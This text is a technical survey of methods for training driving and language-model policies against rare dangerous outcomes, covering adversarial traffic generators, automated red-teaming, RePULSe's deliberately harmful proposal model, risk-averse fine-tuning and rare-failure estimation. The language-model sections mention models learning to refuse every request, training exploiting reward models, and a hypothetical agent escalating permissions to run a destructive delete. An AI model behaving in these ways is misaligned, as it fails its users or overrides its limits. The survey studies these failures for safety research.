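The ADV-0 experiments used recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in MetaDrive. Drivers were trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms, using five random seeds for each, and the results were averaged. In "ordinary" traffic, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Completion is the share of the route the driver covered.

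| Traffic in training | Ordinary: crashes | Ordinary: completion | CAT traffic: crashes | CAT traffic: completion | ADV-0 traffic: crashes | ADV-0 traffic: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 20.9% | 69.2% | 36.8% | 64.2% | 37.4% | 62.2% |
| Hand-designed attacks | 20.1% | 68.2% | 31.1% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 63.7% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 72.0% | 31.3% | 66.7% | 33.2% | 66.0% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 74.2% | 27.1% | 70.4% | 28.9% | 69.5% |

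Drivers trained with ADV-0 crashed less and completed more of their routes in all three kinds of traffic. Because they also improved in ordinary traffic, they did not become safer against attacks by getting worse at normal driving. A version of ADV-0 with a fixed generator had crash rates of 16.7% in ordinary traffic and 31.7% in ADV-0 traffic. Much of the benefit in ordinary traffic therefore came from aiming attacks at the whole return rather than from updating the generator.

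Nie and colleagues also trained drivers in MetaDrive, with these results in adversarial traffic:

| Traffic in training | SAGE traffic: crashes | SAGE traffic: completion | CAT traffic: crashes | CAT traffic: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 44% | 62% | 45% | 67% |
| Hand-written attack rules | 33% | 50% | 35% | 57% |
| CAT | 37% | 58% | 30% | 66% |
| SAGE | 31% | 69% | 31% | 68% |

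They report that the SAGE-trained driver also performed best overall in replayed ordinary traffic. In CAT traffic, the CAT-trained driver crashed slightly less often than the SAGE-trained one, but the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Drivers generally do best against the attacks they trained on, so the results in other generators' traffic matter more.

Some drivers achieved their lower crash rates by driving more slowly and completing less of their routes. In SAGE traffic, the driver trained on hand-written rules drove 32% more slowly than the one trained on recorded traffic and completed only half its route. The CAT-trained driver was 22% slower and completed less of its route. The SAGE-trained driver was slightly faster than the one trained on recorded traffic, so it did not reduce crashes by slowing down.

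In the ADV-0 experiments, by contrast, CAT improved completion in every kind of traffic. Its effect on progress therefore seems to depend on the training setup. The two papers share corresponding authors, Wei Ma and Jian Sun, so neither independently confirms the other's results. It would help if CAT's developers or an outside group repeated the comparison.

All these drivers also crashed often in ordinary scenes, the best one in about 16% of them. Some of those crashes may have happened because recorded vehicles cannot react to a driver who departs from the original path, but it is still unclear whether adversarial training would help a driver that already handles normal traffic well.

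Another ADV-0 test used rare, dangerous scenes from real traffic. When other vehicles could react, the near-miss rate was 63% for ADV-0's drivers, 83% for CAT's and 90% for those trained only on recorded traffic. This test is more convincing than one against generated attacks, because the adversary did not generate the scenes.

### Crashes that a better driver could have avoided

Realistic traffic can still cause an unavoidable crash, as when another car runs a red light at the last moment. A strict realism penalty can also exclude useful examples, such as a car on the wrong side of the road, which is improbable but sometimes avoidable. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether the driver could physically have avoided the crash.

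ScenePilot trains an adversary to find scenes that the driver fails but could have survived. At each moment, it calculates whether braking or steering could still prevent a collision. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 20 metres away, braking alone can't prevent a collision. But the car has one second before impact, and a sideways acceleration of 6 metres per second squared would move it 3 metres in that time, which is enough if it needs to move 2 metres to miss the obstacle. If the obstacle were 15 metres away, the car could move only 1.7 metres sideways and would hit it.

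A separate network learns to estimate the current driver's risk of crashing. Training pushes the adversary to increase this risk while the scene is comfortably survivable, but to make the scene survivable again when escape is about to become impossible. Ruan and colleagues apply this rule at every step because an average over the episode could hide a brief moment when escape is impossible.

However, the calculation may count a scene as survivable even when no real driver could avoid a crash, because it assumes an immediate reaction and the strongest possible braking. If the driver in the example took half a second to react, the car would be only 10 metres from the obstacle when it began to steer, and could move just 0.75 metres sideways before reaching it.

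Ruan and colleagues tested ScenePilot on SafeBench, a set of eight traffic scenarios in the CARLA simulator. For each scenario, they separately fine-tuned a driver on eight routes and tested it on two others. The average collision rate was 85.4% before fine-tuning, 13.4% after fine-tuning on scenes from an earlier generator called ChatScene, and 7.2% after fine-tuning on ScenePilot's scenes. SafeBench's overall score, which combines safety with functionality and etiquette, rose from 0.525 to 0.869 with ChatScene and 0.898 with ScenePilot. These scores suggest that the drivers did not avoid collisions simply by stopping, but they come only from dangerous scenes and don't measure performance in ordinary traffic.

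ScenePilot's advantage over ChatScene depends on two scenarios. The collision rate for lane changes was 12.5% with ScenePilot and 55% with ChatScene, and for unprotected left turns it was 7.5% and 40%. Across the other six scenarios, ScenePilot averaged about 6% and ChatScene about 2%. Scenes nearer the limit of survival were therefore not better for training in every scenario.

The starting driver also observed only the distance to the next waypoint, its speed, its rate of turning and whether a vehicle was ahead. In a separate test of left turns, ScenePilot caused collisions in 57–88% of scenes for three drivers of this kind, but only 11–16% for CARLA's autopilot and two stronger planners. The large improvement after fine-tuning may be partly because the original driver was so poor.

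Another way to avoid implausible attacks is to leave every vehicle's behaviour unchanged. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) train a generator, AdvScene, that decides only where an extra vehicle starts and where it is heading. Ordinary driving policies then control all the vehicles. Adding a vehicle also addresses a weakness of recorded scenes, which may contain little to interact with. In the Waymo data, the recording car never moves in about 20% of scenes.

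AdvScene earns the highest reward when the tested driver hits something with the front of its car while moving. It earns nothing for a crash that is not the driver's fault and loses a point for an invalid scene, such as one with an off-road starting position or a collision in the first second. This discourages unavoidable crashes, but the fault rule is crude because a driver who hits a car that has just cut in front of it would still count as responsible.

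Averaged over 12 combinations of driving policies, AdvScene raised the rate of crashes that were the driver's fault from 0.15% in recorded scenes to 0.97%. SceneControl, a generator designed to place vehicles close together, caused crashes in 9.07% of scenes, compared with 4.20% for AdvScene, but the driver was at fault in only 0.87% of scenes. Counting all crashes would have made SceneControl look much better than AdvScene at finding the driver's mistakes.

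Wu and colleagues did not train a driver on these scenes, so the benefit for training is unproven. AdvScene also has to learn separately for each driving policy, and its gains do not carry over to policies it was not trained on. It avoids bizarre attacks by keeping behaviour unchanged, but it cannot prepare a driver for misbehaviour that those policies never show.

### Showing the driver how to escape

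Designers can ensure that an escape exists by generating it together with the danger. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) does this with supervised learning instead of an adversarial game. The program reconstructs a recorded street as an editable 3D scene, then sends another vehicle towards the recorded car so that both reach the same place at the same time. A path planner searches for a way to brake or swerve out of danger, and the program discards head-on encounters with a moving vehicle if the planner finds no way to swerve clear. The driver learns to imitate the successful manoeuvre.

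Theocharous and colleagues fine-tuned two camera-based driving systems, SparseDrive and UniAD, on 100 ordinary scenes and 100 dangerous ones. They then ran each system 2,000 times in NeuroNCAP, a separate photorealistic simulator in which the system's decisions affect what happens next.

| NeuroNCAP collision rate | SparseDrive before | SparseDrive after | UniAD before | UniAD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
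| Head-on traffic | 69.0% | 50.6% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Stationary obstacles | 56.3% | 19.7% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Traffic from the side | 32.8% | 14.4% | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Overall | 52.7% | 28.2% | 66.7% | 65.2% |

UniAD had learned to imitate the escape routes very well. On 20 held-out dangerous scenes, its average error after three seconds fell from 16.8 to 2.0 metres. But this test compared its planned path with a fixed example, and its decisions could not change the scene. In NeuroNCAP, where it had to replan continuously, the improvement almost disappeared. SparseDrive's error on the same 20 scenes rose from 1.97 to 2.39 metres, even though it became much better at avoiding collisions in NeuroNCAP.

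Theocharous and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the systems plan. SparseDrive chooses from a set of typical paths, and the researchers added nine evasive paths to its original 18 before fine-tuning. UniAD had to learn the manoeuvres without such additions. They did not test this explanation directly, but when they added the paths without training SparseDrive on the dangerous scenes, its collision rate rose to 57.0%, so the extra paths alone were not enough.

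SparseDrive did best after the second of five training rounds and got worse afterwards, so they reported results from the second-round version. If they chose that version using NeuroNCAP, the 28.2% figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

The effect on ordinary driving was mixed. On standard recorded scenes, UniAD's performance hardly changed, but SparseDrive's average error after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and its predicted collision rate rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. SparseDrive's results on UniAD's hardest test show that path error can be a poor measure of safety, so the larger error doesn't prove that SparseDrive got worse at everyday driving. Measuring that would require having it drive through ordinary traffic in a simulator.

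## How is danger sought when the policy is a language model?

When the policy is a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the trajectory is the finished text. If the model works as an agent that runs code or manages files, the trajectory also includes its commands. Most of the dangers a driving policy faces come from other vehicles, but a language model can produce a dangerous output by chance, without any outside cause, because it draws each token at random from the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens.

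The reward usually comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Fine-tuning then raises the average score the reward model gives, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which keeps the text fluent. A dangerous event here is an output with a very low score. Harmful text that the reward model scores highly doesn't count as dangerous, so every result below depends on how accurate the scores are.

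*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes how rare bad outputs are hard to train away in language models too. Ordinary fine-tuning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if the model produces it during training. Otherwise, the probability changes only as a side effect of training on other outputs. A model that gives a disastrous answer once in a million queries would give about 1,000 in a billion queries, but its developers would need around a million training samples to see one.

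### Searching for prompts and searching for replies

Developers can look for prompts that provoke bad replies, or keep the prompt fixed and look for bad replies the model might give.

The search for prompts that make a language model fail is called red-teaming. In automated red-teaming, a second language model often learns to write these prompts. Adversarial training then fine-tunes the first model on them. Repeatedly training the two models in turn, or having one model play both roles, is called adversarial self-play. This is the same kind of game as the one between a driver and trained traffic, and it can go wrong in similar ways. The attacker may settle on one kind of prompt. A model rewarded only for avoiding bad outputs can refuse every request, just as a car can avoid crashes by staying parked, so the reward must also cover useful answers to ordinary prompts.

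Searching for prompts that make a model fail can miss failures that matter in ordinary use. Suppose a model answers a certain hostile prompt badly half the time and an ordinary medical question badly once in 100,000 times. An attacker rewarded for causing failures will choose the hostile prompt. But if users ask the medical question a million times for every time someone types the hostile prompt, the medical question leads to 20 times as many bad answers.

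CeSoR's sampler could make the leading car brake hard because braking was part of the context. A language model's only context is the prompt, and the remaining randomness is in the policy's own choice of tokens. A sampler that sets only the context therefore cannot make a rare reply to a given prompt more common. Zhao and colleagues add that the adversarial training they know of samples replies from the model itself and then filters them, so rare replies remain rare even when the prompts are hostile. They present their search for replies as a complement to the search for prompts, and it works with both ordinary and hostile prompts.

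### How RePULSe works

Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model, the proposal, to produce the bad replies that the policy itself has become unlikely to give. For a prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the policy gives reply y, and r(y) the reply's score. The proposal should imitate the target distribution

σ(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−λ · r(y)).

The exponential favours replies with low scores, and the factor p(y) keeps the search on replies that the policy might give. Without p(y), the search could return mostly low-scoring nonsense that the policy would almost never produce.

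The parameter λ determines how rare a bad reply can be before its share of the target distribution becomes negligible. The table shows this share when a good reply scores 5 and a bad one scores −5.

| Probability under the policy | Share of the target, λ = 1 | Share of the target, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.002% | 33% |

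Another target keeps only replies that score below some threshold, so it consists entirely of bad replies, however rare they are. In limited tests, Zhao and colleagues found that this worked less well than the exponential target. They suspect this is because the proposal learns nothing when none of its samples fall below the threshold, whereas the exponential target always gives more weight to the worse of two replies.

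For each prompt, training goes through five steps:

1. The proposal writes several replies, and the reward model scores them.
2. An update moves the proposal closer to the target distribution.
3. The program gives these replies self-normalised importance weights, so that they represent the target.
4. The policy writes its own replies to the same prompt.
5. An update changes the policy using both sets of replies.

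The update in step 5 follows the direction

E_p[(r − b) · ∇ log p] − c · E_σ[∇ log p],

where b is a baseline and c sets the strength of the second term. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second lowers the probability of replies from the target distribution.

RePULSe changes both the sampling and the goal. The gradient of ln E_p[exp(−λr)] is exactly E_σ[∇ log p], so apart from sampling error, the update raises

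E[r] − c · ln E_p[exp(−λr)].

The policy's objective is the expected score plus cλ times the entropic risk score, which makes it risk-averse. The proposal is a risk-seeking sampler that makes the second term easier to estimate. If the samples came from the policy itself, they would contain fewer and fewer bad replies as the policy improved.

The proposal also has to cover many kinds of bad reply, or the policy could learn to avoid one kind and keep producing the others. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the proposal to minimise the divergence KL(σ‖q), where σ is the target distribution and q is the proposal's, instead of the reverse, KL(q‖σ). Suppose the target contains two kinds of bad reply in equal shares, but the proposal produces the first kind 99.9% of the time. KL(σ‖q) is then about 2.8, and it would grow without limit as the second kind's share approached zero. KL(q‖σ) is about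 0.69, and it could not exceed 0.693 even if the proposal never produced the second kind. A proposal trained on the reverse divergence could therefore more easily settle on one kind of bad reply, like the adversary that pushed a pendulum over in only one direction.

### What RePULSe achieved

The first test was small enough to calculate the probability of a bad output instead of estimating it from samples. DistilGPT2, a small language model, continued the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and an output was bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Two standard methods, PPO and RLOO (a policy gradient method that uses the average score of the other replies as its baseline), quickly reduced this probability and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended much lower. The average reward was nearly identical for all methods.

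The first of the two larger tests used a model with 135 million parameters that wrote up to 20 tokens, and the second used one with a billion parameters that wrote up to 100. Both models trained on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. A reply counted as bad if it scored below −5 in the first test, where most scores lay between −5 and 5, or below −7 in the second, where scores usually lay between −10 and 10. Zhao and colleagues chose these thresholds by reading replies, so that most replies below them were plainly bad, but some milder failures scored too high to be counted.

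RePULSe needs two sets of replies per update, one from the policy and one from the proposal model. For a fair comparison, every method used the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many policy updates as the others. Two of the other methods help separate the effect of sampling from the effect of the training objective. One had no proposal model but added an exponential penalty to the reward for low scores. The other was RePULSe with the policy's own samples in place of the proposal's.

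With the smaller model, RePULSe achieved a higher average return than its rivals at the same low rate of bad replies. It also improved this trade-off with the billion-parameter model, and measuring CVaR instead of the rate of bad replies led to similar conclusions. The rivals included both partial versions, so the improvement did not come only from a more cautious goal.

These tests were too small to measure failures as rare as the one-in-a-million case that motivates the work. Each trained version of the smaller model gave 50,000 test replies, and each version of the larger one gave 10,000. Even if a version gave no bad replies, a tester could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about 1 in 17,000 for the smaller model or 1 in 3,300 for the larger.

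Zhao and colleagues also ran an automated attack that adds text to a prompt to provoke a particular bad reply. RePULSe appeared to reduce the attack's success rate, although the training had not targeted this kind of attack. The test used only ten prompts, so the evidence is weak.

RePULSe's advantage depends on the policy being almost fully trained. If further ordinary updates would still help a lot, RePULSe loses a lot by giving up half of them. The experiments used a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, which made training settle quickly. With a weaker penalty, RePULSe could still beat other methods that had made the same number of passes through the prompts, but it did much worse than those that had made twice as many. Zhao and colleagues expect it to do better in such cases too if training runs long enough, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

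The method may also be harder to use on better models. If a model rarely gives bad replies from the start, the proposal has few examples to learn from, and a larger model may have more kinds of bad replies to find. It is therefore unclear whether RePULSe would work on the most capable models.

The proposal is a safety problem because it is deliberately trained to be harmful. The models in these experiments were too weak to do much damage, but a capable proposal could do a lot if someone stole or released it. Zhao and colleagues respond that anyone could get a similar model by running ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reversed, so the technique adds little capability. That is a fair point about publishing the method, but a developer who used it at scale would still have to guard the resulting model.

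### Risk-averse fine-tuning without a special sampler

Developers can also change the training goal without changing how they sample replies. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapted CeSoR's soft risk schedule to RLHF. The method first fine-tunes the model on positive or non-toxic text, so that it already gives some good replies when the schedule begins. It has no equivalent of CeSoR's cross-entropy sampler, so training can use only the bad replies that turn up in ordinary sampling.

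In the tests, GPT-2 had to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone and toxic comments in a non-toxic one. The table gives the average score on the worst prompts, and higher is better.

| Task | Original GPT-2 | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

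The gains on the two toxicity tasks are large compared with the variation between the three training runs. The gain on film reviews is less certain, because the standard deviations were 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, also improved on film reviews, from −1.51 to −1.11, in a single training run.

Risk aversion came with a slight rise in perplexity, from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 on film reviews. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Chaudhary and colleagues treat the small size of the rise as evidence that the replies remain coherent, but they measured perplexity on a fixed set of positive reviews, not on the model's own replies. In one of their examples, the prompt describes a film as awful and its plot as stupid, and the risk-averse model continues the review by praising the acting as fantastic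 and saying the reviewer would watch the film over and over. The reply scores well for sentiment but hardly makes sense in the same review.

These experiments mainly address hard prompts rather than rare replies. The published comparison of settings used risk levels from 20% to 40%, far above one in a million. Each batch also contained many different prompts, so prompts that reliably lead to low scores could make up most of the tail. As with RoML's hard tasks, this helps the model handle difficult conditions but does much less to prevent rare bad replies to ordinary prompts.

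A developer using this method has to choose the risk level α before training and train another model to change it. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) makes α an input, so that one model can be stricter for medical advice than for creative writing. A small network converts α into a mixture of five sets of parameter changes, which is added to parts of the language model. This increased the number of parameters by about 1% and the training time by 8%.

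Their training uses the definition of CVaR with an adjustable threshold. Another network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and risk level, and a reply with regularised reward G gets the value

η − (1/α) · max(η − G, 0).

With η = 2 and α = 20%, a reply with a reward of 3 gets a value of 2, while one with a reward of 1 gets 2 − 5 × 1 = −3. Each prompt has its own threshold, so this objective compares a reply with other possible replies to the same prompt. It therefore addresses occasional bad replies to ordinary prompts more directly than ranking a mixed batch does.

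Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, at risk levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it at levels in between. The table compares it with models trained by Chaudhary's method at a single level. Scores are CVaR at the tested level, and higher is better.

| Model | Harm avoidance, α = 20% | Harm avoidance, α = 80% | Film reviews, α = 20% | Film reviews, α = 80% |
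|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Trained at 10% only | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at 90% only | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The risk-conditioned model almost matched models trained for each risk level, and stating the level in the prompt worked less well than training. But on harm avoidance, the model trained only at 10% did nearly as well as the risk-conditioned model at every level, so risk conditioning added little. It helped more on film reviews at 80%, where the risk-conditioned model scored 0.90 and the model trained only at 10% scored 0.79, although the standard deviations were 0.20 and 0.25.

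An adjustable setting is useful mainly because strict caution can make a model less helpful. The benchmark scores measure harm, toxicity or sentiment, not how much a stricter setting reduces helpfulness. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores come mostly from reward models, which training can exploit. As a check, they had a separate language model judge the safety of the replies, and it also rated the risk-conditioned model close to the specifically trained ones. They report comparable results for models with up to 8 billion parameters.

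### Estimating outputs as rare as one in a billion

None of the methods above can show that a bad output has become as rare as one in a billion. Ordinary sampling is as impractical here as it is for rare crashes, so *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses a proposal model instead. The method leaves the original model unchanged and measures how often that model would produce a given event in reply to a fixed prompt.

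The proposal is a copy of the original model whose weights training has changed to make the event common. The program then samples outputs from the proposal and corrects the count with importance weights. If the proposal produces the event in a share ρ of its outputs, the relative variance of an estimate from N outputs is

(1/N) · [(1 − ρ)/ρ + D/ρ],

where D measures how unevenly the proposal has amplified the different ways the event can happen. With ρ = 0.5 and D = 1, an estimate with a typical error of 10% takes 300 outputs, however rare the event originally was. With D = 1,000, it takes about 200,000. Making the event common is therefore only half of the task.

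At the start, the event never occurs, so the program has no examples to learn from. Unlike methods that need such examples to begin, it can still make progress by raising a surrogate. This is a quantity that the program can calculate for every output and that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is the appearance of a particular word, the surrogate is that word's log-probability averaged over all positions, which changes long before the word appears.

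A penalty keeps the proposal's next-token probabilities close to the original model's at every step. The program strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven and relaxes it when they are stable. Yang and colleagues do not try to reduce D directly, because a batch gives a misleading estimate of it. The outputs that contribute most to D are the ones to which the proposal gives too little probability, so they seldom appear in the batch. The penalty limits how far the proposal concentrates on a few kinds of output, but it cannot recover a kind that the surrogate misses.

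The tests covered 319 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters. In most cases the event was a single word appearing, because the model's next-token probabilities then give an accurate reference value even at one in a billion. Other events required three words, or a high score from a profanity classifier. The table shows how many GPT-2 outputs were needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability.

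| Event | Natural probability | Ordinary sampling | With the proposal | Saving in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word in 50 tokens (average of ten events) | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order, in 10 tokens | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| The same words in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
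| "the", "was", "and" in that order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | none (about 60 times more expensive) |

The method is worth the extra training only for very rare events. The probability of the same three words is harder to estimate when they can appear in any order, because the proposal has to cover every ordering. For single words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 128 outputs after training were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, on average. An estimate this rough could still help a developer who only needs to know whether a failure's probability is closer to one in a million or one in a billion.

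However, a word is much easier to specify than a real failure. Yang and colleagues discuss, but did not test, an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. They suggest that the surrogate could reward any delete command, since the failure cannot happen without one. This would also amplify harmless attempts, but that only wastes samples. A surrogate that missed some ways of deleting data could make the estimate far too low. The method was also less efficient with Gemma-2 than with GPT-2, perhaps because Gemma-2 chooses among about five times as many tokens.

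The outputs it finds show how the original model might fail, and Yang and colleagues suggest they could help guide alignment. They might also help RePULSe with models that rarely give bad replies, since the surrogate provides a signal before the first failure. Using them in training would still require a reward model or another test to detect the failure.

### When the best outputs matter more than the worst

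Some methods give extra weight to rare good outputs instead. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, introduce TailRL, which makes the policy itself risk-seeking. For rewards between 0 and 1, it maximises

∫₀¹ log P(r > t) dt,

the average log-probability of exceeding a reward threshold t. Ordinary expected reward is the same integral without the logarithm. The logarithm gives each threshold a weight of 1/P(r > t), so the thresholds that the policy seldom reaches count most.

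In a group of samples, TailRL divides the credit for each threshold equally among the outputs that exceed it. If four outputs have rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the top three split the credit for thresholds below 0.5, so each gets 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17. The best output also gets all the credit for thresholds from 0.5 to 1, which brings its total weight to 0.67, four times that of each middle output, though its reward is only twice as large.

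Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL by training a language model to make slow programs faster. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and the speed-up for a correct one, so copying the original gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's attempts were incorrect and only 2.1% were correct and faster. Models trained with two ordinary methods, GRPO and RLOO, learned to copy the original. Over 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward was just below 1. The model trained with TailRL wrote correct programs less often, but its average reward was 2.92. Its best program in 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, while the best from the other two models was slightly slower than the original.

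GRPO and RLOO were therefore worse even at maximising average reward. Fast programs were too rare in their batches for training to favour them over copying, and they became rarer as copying increased. Sampling misses dangerous outputs for the same reason, but those are at the low-reward end of the distribution.

TailRL's lower rate of correct programs is acceptable here because a developer can test every program and keep only the fastest correct one, so a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time. The same policy would be a poor choice for an agent that deletes files or sends money, because its failures would do harm before anyone could discard them.

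## What can be done when the danger cannot be staged?

Most of the methods so far need a way to produce danger on demand, usually a simulator, but for some tasks no simulator is accurate enough. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a small car to drive fast over rough ground, where the vehicle's behavior is hard to model accurately. Such an agent has to learn in the real world, where a crash can damage the robot or require someone to reset it. Designers can either learn more from the few bad trajectories they have or limit how much danger the agent faces during training.

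### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected return after each action in each state. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest predictions. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of returns, so a program can calculate the CVaR of any action directly instead of collecting a batch of complete trajectories and discarding all but the worst. The program can also store the data from a crash and learn from it many times.

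Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained a critic to predict the mean and variance of the return, and assumed that returns follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, CVaR is the mean minus k standard deviations, where k depends only on the risk level α and is 2.06 at α = 5% and 2.67 at α = 1%. The formula printed in the paper instead gives a k of only 0.79 at α = 1%, and 0.29 at α = 100%, where it should be zero. If the code uses that formula, the risk levels below indicate only relative caution. The policy takes α as an input, so a user can make it more or less cautious after training.

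The policies controlled a simulated car's acceleration as it turned left across traffic or merged onto a highway. Tang and colleagues first tried to make the car safer by raising the collision penalty from 50 to values such as 1,000, but the resulting policies often didn't attempt the manoeuvre. They then tested the CVaR policies in traffic that was faster or denser than in training. At α = 2%, the car completed every left turn without a collision, while PPO, which maximises expected return, collided in 15–49% of trials. The merging results were less favourable. The table gives the range over six traffic conditions, with 100 trials in each.

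| Merging policy | Collisions | Completed merges |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| α = 30% | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| α = 60% | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| α = 100% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG, maximising expected return | 1–5% | 95–99% |

Tang and colleagues write that their method kept the success rate high, but when the task was merging, the most cautious policy avoided collisions mainly by failing to merge. DDPG, the method they built on, completed nearly every merge with few collisions.

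The normal distribution is also a poor model of rare disasters. The fast policy from the earlier example returns 10 in 99% of trajectories and −100 in the rest, so its mean is 8.9 and its standard deviation is about 10.9. At α = 1%, a normal distribution with these values has a CVaR of about −20, but the policy's true CVaR is −100. The lucky policy, which usually returns 8 and occasionally 118, has the same standard deviation. At α = 5%, its CVaR under a normal distribution would be about −14, although it never returns less than 8.

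### RACER: caution about unfamiliar actions

RACER's critic divides the possible returns into bins and predicts a probability for each, so it can represent crashes as a small, separate group of outcomes. It also accounts for the agent's uncertainty when it has too little data to predict an outcome. During training, this uncertainty causes more of the failures than randomness in the environment does.

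RACER trains several critics independently and pools their predictions. These predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones, where the pooled distribution is therefore wider. Suppose one critic predicts a certain return of 10, while another predicts a 10% chance of −100 and otherwise 10. At α = 5%, their CVaRs are 10 and −100, which average −45. The pooled distribution has a 5% chance of −100, so its CVaR is −100. Stachowicz and Levine proved that the pooled CVaR is never higher than the average of the separate ones. Pan and colleagues' ensemble, by contrast, measured only how much its members' predictions differed.

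RACER also limits the policy's actions. The car starts with a low top speed, and the program raises the limit when the critics predict that this will improve CVaR. To keep the limit from rising too early, training makes the critics' predictions less certain for actions beyond it.

Stachowicz and Levine tested RACER on a one-tenth-scale car that learned to drive around an outdoor figure-eight course. They compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that maximises expected return. The car failed four times during training with SAC and twice with RACER. Two of the SAC failures happened at over 2 metres per second, but neither of the RACER failures did. RACER reached a higher average speed, 3.32 metres per second compared with 2.92. The failure counts are too small to show much on their own. If each of the six failures was equally likely to happen with either method, RACER would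 have two or fewer about a third of the time.

The simulations are stronger evidence. The table gives the number of rollovers during 250,000 training steps and the final speed in metres per second, both averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Flat ground: rollovers | Flat ground: speed | Bumpy ground: rollovers | Bumpy ground: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| CVaR with a normal distribution (WCSAC) | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
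| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without uncertainty from lack of data | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without action limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

RACER reduced rollovers by more than 70% compared with SAC and produced a faster car. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that rare crashes distort an ordinary critic's predictions, so fewer crashes make learning easier. The action limits prevented about a third of the rollovers while barely reducing final speed. Moderate caution, which meant focusing on about the worst 10% of returns, produced a faster car than no caution, but speed fell sharply when the focus narrowed to the worst 5% or less.

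RACER needs a set of actions the designer already knows are fairly safe, such as driving slowly. It also has to learn about rollovers from experience or from similar situations. In one simulated rollover, only one of the critics predicted the danger beforehand. Pooling preserved that warning, but pooling would not have helped if no critic had predicted the danger. Stachowicz and Levine say their method reduces failures without guaranteeing safety, and that full-sized self-driving cars would need a true safety constraint.

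Tang and colleagues' method and RACER both choose actions by the CVaR of the return from the current state onwards. Lim and Malik found counterexamples to this rule, so the policies do not necessarily maximise the CVaR of complete trips, though they may still be usefully cautious.

### Using every trajectory

Other methods still optimize the CVaR of the whole trajectory's return, but they also use the trajectories that the ordinary CVaR gradient discards. This reduces wasted data and lets the policy learn from successful trajectories, without requiring control over the environment.

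**Mixture policies** rely on the observation that a cautious agent often needs to behave differently from an ordinary one only in a few places. On an empty highway, for example, both would simply follow the road. Luo and colleagues therefore combine two policies:

π(a|s) = w(s) · π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) · πₙ(a|s).

The risk-neutral policy πₙ learns to maximise expected return from all the trajectories collected so far. The CVaR gradient trains only the adjustable policy π′ and the weight w(s), which determines how often the agent uses π′ in state s. Since πₙ already reaches the goal fairly often, fewer trajectories end with the same low return, and the CVaR gradient is less likely to vanish.

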